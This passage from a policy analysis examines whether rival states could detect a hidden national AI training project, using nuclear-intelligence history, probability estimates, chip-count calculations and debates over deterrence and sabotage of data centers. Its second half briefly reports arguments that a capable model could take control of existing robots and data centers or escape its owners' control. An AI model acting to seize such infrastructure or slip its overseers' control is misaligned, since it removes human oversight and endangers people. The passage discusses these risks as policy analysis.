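The table includes only programs that eventually came to light. An analyst compiling it in 1988 would have had to leave out Biopreparat or list it as an unproven suspicion, though the program was already 17 years old. Other programs may be similarly unknown or unproven today. Leaving them out would make rivals look quicker and more successful at detecting hidden programs than they were.

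Projects that a government abandoned early are also missing. They were probably small, and rivals had little time to find them. Including them would lower the share of programs that rivals discovered, but it would have little bearing on whether rivals would discover a project that grows to 100,000 chips.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they gain only if others know about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993. Baker adds that the weapons programs that basic IAEA inspections missed all ended, through discovery or abandonment, before they produced a weapon.

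These reasons apply less well to AI. A government can use a secret model to write software, plan operations or break into networks, and the model may be more useful if it stays secret. An abandoned nuclear program also leaves contaminated buildings and discrepancies in declared nuclear material, while an abandoned AI project leaves ordinary chips that somebody else can use.

### Which way analysts err

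Bollfrass calculated that American and British estimates of other countries' nuclear programs were right well over 90% of the time. That does not mean they would have found 90% of secret programs, because most countries are not building a bomb and an agency that always said "no program" would also score high. His count of errors is more informative, as it shows that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

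That ratio may not carry over to AI. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. Washington and Beijing expect one in AI. The study also found that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

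The same British committee erred in both directions when it assessed India. In July 1965 it overstated India's abilities, saying that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 it predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and it promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. India exploded its first device in May 1974, five years and four months after the first of the 1969 reports, and ministers did not get the promised warning.

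### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, The New York Times reported that American satellites had seen thousands of North Koreans digging a large underground complex in a mountainside, about 40 kilometers from the nuclear site at Yongbyon. Some US officials thought it would hold a plutonium reactor or a plutonium separation plant. Either facility would have broken a 1994 agreement in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The suspicion was reasonable, because North Korea had already understated how much plutonium it had separated and was now digging under a mountain near its main nuclear site.

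North Korea denied the accusation and at first demanded $300 million for a visit, but in March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in. The United States also promised a large amount of food aid, which it described as a separate matter. When the American team arrived that May, it found a big network of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that there was no reactor or separation plant at Kumchang-ri and that the tunnels had the wrong size and layout for a reactor. They were also poorly suited to a separation plant, though North Korea could have adapted them with major changes. A second visit in May 2000 found the site still empty.

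The visit was good evidence because North Korea, although it had nine months to clear the tunnels, could not easily have changed their shape. A visit to an empty data hall would prove less, because the same hall would suit a secret training run or a bank equally well. The inspectors would have to ask where the chips had gone.

The analysts were wrong about the site but right to distrust the North Korean government, which in 2010 showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant at Yongbyon that outsiders had not known about. Finding a site empty should sharply lower the estimated probability that it houses a hidden project, but should lower the probability that the country has one somewhere much less.

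### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Three official inquiries examined why the agencies had been so wrong.

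The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had the weapons, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the agencies also had no sources of their own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. And analysts had built new judgments on old ones without passing on the doubts about the old ones. Such doubts compound. If a conclusion depends on five independent judgments, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33% (0.8⁵).

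Lord Butler's British inquiry, published the same month, found that official assessments had leaned toward the worst case. It attributed this partly to the agencies overcorrecting after they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war.

A commission that President Bush appointed, under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong". Analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, so that they required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. The commission's other findings match the errors in the worked examples above:

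- Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes suited conventional rockets better, and they were right. The CIA had not asked carefully enough how likely the purchase was without a nuclear program.
- Analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002, but satellites had also begun photographing the sites more often.
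- Daily briefings to senior officials repeated a few reports so often that readers thought many sources agreed. Much of the case on biological weapons came from the one engineer code-named Curveball.

The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage doubt. It had no authority to examine how politicians used the estimates, so it could not determine how much the error affected the decision to invade.

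One possible remedy is to put a single office in charge of all the evidence. Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany's wartime bomb program because General Groves controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet one because nobody did, according to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*. The comparison has only two cases, and Allied armies could enter Germany and seize its laboratories, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. A single office can also spread one bad assumption to every reader, a danger the Iraq case illustrates. The CIA and the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes, and the estimate recorded this useful disagreement, but its conclusion did not change.

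### If the response is sabotage

A false alarm does little harm if the response is a question or a visit. The one at Kumchang-ri led to months of tension and perhaps some American food aid to North Korea. A false alarm would do far more harm under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence proposal in which states sabotage or bomb a rival's dangerous AI project.

At the 34% in the example above, two of every three such attacks would hit an innocent site. Suppose the choice is only between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking is then worthwhile if:

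chance of a project > loss from a mistaken attack ÷ (loss from a mistaken attack + gain from stopping a real project)

If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, the threshold is 50%. If it would do three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. At 34%, stopping a real project would have to do about twice as much good as a mistaken attack would do harm. The main weakness of the calculation is that someone who believes a hidden project could give its owner lasting dominance will put the gain so high that almost any suspicion justifies an attack. The same reasoning helped to make the case for invading Iraq. The calculation also leaves out less drastic options, such as demanding a visit first.

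The losses could be large. A large data center costs billions of dollars, and hospitals and banks may depend on it. Bombing one could kill its staff and start a war between nuclear powers. The invasion of Iraq led to the deaths of about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Smaller attacks can be mistakes too. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which US officials had linked to nerve gas based on a soil sample. The evidence looked weaker under scrutiny, and the factory had made a large share of the country's medicines.

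Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, would kill fewer people, but the attacker might never learn that the target was innocent and could repeat the mistake. A government whose open, civilian site was sabotaged would also have a new reason to hide its next one.

### Beijing's new military complex

One published suspicion is specific enough to test the method on. China is building a military complex of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing, ten times the size of the Pentagon. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that it could hide a data center campus for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He points to signs of underground construction, room to expand and a lake that could supply cooling water. A military headquarters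 would also explain heavy security. Based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site.

The ordinary explanation is that the complex is a military command center, as it appears to be. Military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*. A new national headquarters would need guards, tunnels and a lot of land with or without AI chips inside.

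If there is a 5% chance that China has a large hidden project, and a 10% chance that such a project would be at this site, the prior for this site is 0.5%. The size of the complex and the digging are perhaps twice as likely if it also holds an AI campus than if it doesn't, which raises the probability to about 1%. If there was a 50% chance that Webster's review would have found an AI campus's power and cooling equipment, finding nothing lowers the probability back to about 0.5%. Doubling or tripling any of these guesses would still give a small number.

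Webster adds, correctly, that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. This can only reduce the weight of an empty search. If concealment were certain to work, the review would provide no evidence and the figure would stay at 1%, not rise.

His argument for a single site is that training slows down when distant buildings have to exchange data. A state that feared an attack might still prefer to keep its most valuable chips away from its commanders, who would be among the first targets in a war.

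Finding computers there would not prove that the building hides an AI project either, because a modern headquarters needs them. Analysts could instead look for things a headquarters would not need, such as substations and cooling plant large enough for 100,000 H100s, and compare new satellite images with older ones. Orders for electrical transformers would also help, as would an account from a contractor who had seen the racks.

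## What a hidden project could achieve before it is found

A hidden project threatens its rivals only if it can do something important before they find it. Whether it can depends on its chips, the methods it can borrow, and what the open projects are doing in the meantime.

### Half a million chips against 200 million

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed comparison for Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030.

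One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the start of 2029 the world has roughly 200 million, about half of them used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has 1/400 of the world's AI computing power and 1/200 of the amount used for research. No single openly operating company would have all the research chips. If five companies shared them equally, each would have 40 times as many chips as the covert project, rather than 200 times.

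The covert project would still be large by the standards of 2026, and it would have the better training methods of 2029. A 100-day training run on all its chips would use about three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The ratio of 1 to 200 should therefore do little to reassure a government that fears cyberattacks by a model at today's level, though it matters more to one that fears being overtaken.

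The branch is also not the worst case. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 1/67 of the research total.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

The forecasters argue that computing power is a main driver of AI progress, so a project with far less of it progresses far more slowly. A project's chip supply limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments it can run to find better methods, and how many AI agents it can use as researchers. The forecasters combine a model of AI progress with a model of hidden sites to estimate how long a covert project would need.

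According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, it would be "somewhere north of a decade" before a project with the untraced 1.5% of chips could gain a decisive strategic advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The post's author wrote some of the scenario's text but says the post is only his own opinion.

A rough calculation shows what this figure depends on. Suppose a hidden project never gets another chip, but better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by the same factor every year. The time it needs to match what the open projects could do at the start of 2029 is:

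years = log(open research chips ÷ hidden chips) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

| Hidden chips | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4.8 years | 7.6 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.8 years | 6.1 years | 10 years |

Tripling the chips saves only one year if methods improve threefold a year, the historical average that Scher and colleagues use. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, the smaller project takes more than eight years longer. The forecasters' "decade" therefore depends more on how fast methods improve than on exactly how many chips are missing.

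The calculation is only a guide. It estimates how long the project would take to reach the open projects' starting position, which may be well short of superintelligence. It also treats better methods as a perfect substitute for chips. This makes the hidden project look faster than it would be, because some methods only help at a large scale and finding them takes experiments, which also need chips.

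### Leaked methods and worn-out chips

A hidden project can copy published methods for free, but it has to obtain its own chips. Plan A would therefore let open projects grow mostly by adding chips, while regulators held back new methods. By 2029 the hidden project would have fewer new methods to copy and would be competing against open projects with an enormous number of chips.

The plan would also require companies to publish their research, which seems to work against the slowdown. The forecasters expect companies to spend less on discoveries that competitors get for free. But according to a comment in the discussion AI Futures Project opened on the scenario, one of the forecasters agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

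The scenario shows how a leak could happen. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. The scenario describes pursuing this research as "a huge gift" to any covert project, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute beyond the two sides' relative power. If the presidents failed to agree, the company could develop the method, publish it and save the hidden project years of work.

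Chips also wear out. A participant in the same discussion thought most fail after about five years of use and could not recall the supplement on covert projects addressing this. If that lifetime is right, a hidden project that could not replace its chips would run out of them before it caught up at twofold improvement. But the five-year figure is one person's understanding, and slower failure would matter less. If 10% of the chips failed each year, the cluster would still do about 6.5 years' worth of full-capacity work in ten years.

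The AI Futures team thinks hidden projects would be much more worrying if governments made the deal after AI could automate most of the programming in AI research. A project that began with such AI would need fewer people and improve its methods faster.

### When a small cluster would be enough

The strongest technical objection to the model is that someone may discover a far more efficient way to train AI. One critic in the Plan A discussion thinks researchers will probably find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. A common but very uncertain estimate puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is also the peak speed of one H100. By that estimate, 500,000 H100s have the raw computing power of 500,000 brains, though nobody knows how to use that power as efficiently as brains do.

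Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on computing power, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. Past progress supports this but doesn't rule out an exception. Astral Codex Ten accepts that chips and methods will keep improving until a dangerous model needs only the equipment of a university laboratory. After that, no agreement based on counting chips would work, because anyone could hide a few scattered computers.

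Restricting publication would not solve the problem. One critic wanted Chinese and American researchers to watch each other's laboratories and keep discoveries from the public. Someone else pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient method, and they are the two actors best able to hide a cluster.

A hidden project also matters more if the open ones stop, because a project that would lag in an open race would be far ahead under a ban. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI. A hidden run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days would use less compute than Grok 4's training run, but about 300 times the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

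Some plans would have governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, which is stricter than AI Futures Project's own Plan A. AI Futures Project considers a case under these stricter plans in which a hidden project has 100,000 chips, a number that would be worth little under Plan A. In this case, the hidden project has improved its methods 10-fold or 100-fold since 2030 and is only a few years from automating AI research. AI Futures Project says it is unclear how such a case would go.

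The proponent of dismantling the factories was less worried because he thought the United States and China would be too afraid of AI to try. He also put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%. He argued that a clever model in a world without many chips or robots would have to build an army of machines from nothing, which rivals would see, whereas under Plan A it could take control of existing robots and data centers. His assumption about fear is the weak point. Another participant replied that if both governments feared AI, they would agree on a lower limit and then have the same incentive to exceed it.

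The fastest way for a hidden project to close the gap in ability would be to steal a rival's finished model, though it would still have too few chips to run as many copies as the rival or to train the next model. Plan A therefore limits the data connections of its monitored sites so tightly that stealing a model over the network would take decades. Today's data centers have no such limits. One theft would give a hidden project a temporary advantage, but a project that could keep stealing might never need to catch up by itself.

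### Deterrence when rivals cannot see the target

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that states will not let a rival gain dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival trying would try to stop it, first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. If every state expects this, none should attempt to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt, and Wang think the leading powers are already in this position.

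Mutual assured AI malfunction is the idea that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could strike back. Hiding weapons supports nuclear deterrence, since a submarine the enemy cannot find guarantees retaliation and neither side gains by striking first. Hiding an AI project undermines deterrence because rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not found. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects, since a visible data center is the easiest target.

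A simple calculation shows how good rivals must be at finding projects. Leave aside the cost of the chips and suppose a state gains something if its project succeeds and loses something if rivals find it in time. Hiding is a bad bet only if:

chance of being found in time > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the gain from success equals the loss from being caught, a chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter a hidden project. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed 91%. A government that believes superintelligence would bring lasting dominance will expect a very large gain, so moderately good detection would not deter it. A government that mainly wants a better hacking tool has less to gain and is easier to deter.

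The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals cannot observe progress toward superintelligence reliably enough for the proposal to work. Satellites can find data centers, but a breakthrough in methods inside one may change nothing outside. *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar argument about Plan A, which would let each country destroy the other's AI chips. Radar in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can show both sides that missiles are in the air, and each side knows the other can see them. A warning about AI would instead come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

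Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not need perfect visibility. They argue that spies and hackers can learn a great deal about a rival's laboratories, and that a state unsure how far it can go before its rival acts has a reason to stop well short of that point. They also expect a serious attempt at superintelligence to be hard to conceal because it would need so much computing power.

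The reply is convincing for today's leading companies, which have thousands of employees and data centers that outsiders have already mapped. It is weaker for a state project with a few hundred carefully chosen people inside an ordinary cloud company. Rivals might know the data center existed and still have no reason to single it out. Ambiguity may make the owner more cautious, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

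### Preparing to strike

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes, examines how the United States and China might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Center for a New American Security published it in late August 2026. Its summary recommends an exercise in which officials would rehearse when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

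The options in the report include sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with "the most escalation risk". Both articles say the report treats AGI as inevitable, but the report's summary says it assumes AGI for the sake of argument and makes no judgment about whether it will come. The report also recommends an exercise and preparation, and does not go as far as calling for an attack.

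*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that it could one day become official policy. It also argued that any supercomputer or power grid could become a target once governments called it a strategic threat. The commentary has an obvious political purpose, but the concern is reasonable because the same data centers serve hospitals and banks.

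Like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal depends on being able to observe rivals' AI progress. CNAS acknowledges that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", and TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had it. An exercise could help by making officials decide in advance what evidence would justify each response. But the target list would include only known sites, so publishing such plans could push the most sensitive work elsewhere.

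Plan A tries to make the threat more balanced by putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that this would be stable, because each side might attack early during a false alarm for fear of losing its own chips. A hidden cluster would be the only one the other side couldn't reach, which would make it more valuable to the state that owned it.

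### Found early, found late or never found

If rivals find the project early, the state hiding it gains almost nothing. It has paid for chips and secrecy, and it may lose export licenses, a treaty or the building itself, as Syria lost its building at al-Kibar. A state that lied only about the use of a known data center would lose less money, since it could rent the chips to customers again. Rivals would be less likely to believe either state's next denial.

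If rivals discover the project late, the state may already have a valuable model. Bombing the data center would destroy the chips that run the model but not copies stored elsewhere. The state would have a head start, but the discovery would push rivals to speed up. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within months of the 1949 Soviet atomic test. An AI head start may also bring less advantage than expected. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the current American lead over China at about eight months and says it is uncertain whether such a lead would bring dominance.

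If rivals never find the project, the gains depend on what the state can do without revealing it. CNAS points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. A secret model could plan operations, help design weapons or write hacking tools. It could hardly transform a national economy, because that would take millions of chips and many people would notice. The state could also lose control of the model, and a secret project has no outside evaluators who might spot the danger beforehand.

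The earlier programs went a median of six years before being confidently identified. As a rough guide, if a hidden AI project had the same median and an equal chance of discovery every year, that chance would be about 11%.

| Years the project needs | Chance it is still hidden |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 13 | 22% |

These figures come from only seven cases, all eventually discovered, so they may understate how long a well-hidden project would last. On the other hand, none of the seven had to run hundreds of megawatts of equipment continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a project of 500,000 would need at least five sites of that size.

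The outcome depends most on how quickly methods improve. In the earlier calculation, a project with 500,000 chips needs about five years at threefold improvement and 13 at 1.5-fold, so its chance of finishing before rivals identify it falls from more than half to about a fifth. These estimates don't account for chips wearing out, which would lower the chance further.

The progress of open rivals matters almost as much. If they race ahead, a project that stays hidden for ten years may still end up with an outdated model. If they stop, as under a strict ban, the same project could be the most advanced in the world after its first training run. If a deal collapsed, the hidden project would again face far larger competitors, and its lead would last only until they redirected their chips. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within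 ten years at about 48%.

Rivals that suspect a hidden project might not act right away. The United States and Israel needed photographs from inside al-Kibar before they were confident that it housed a reactor. If governments wait for equally good evidence about a data center, a project they began to suspect after two years could still run long enough to finish a model.
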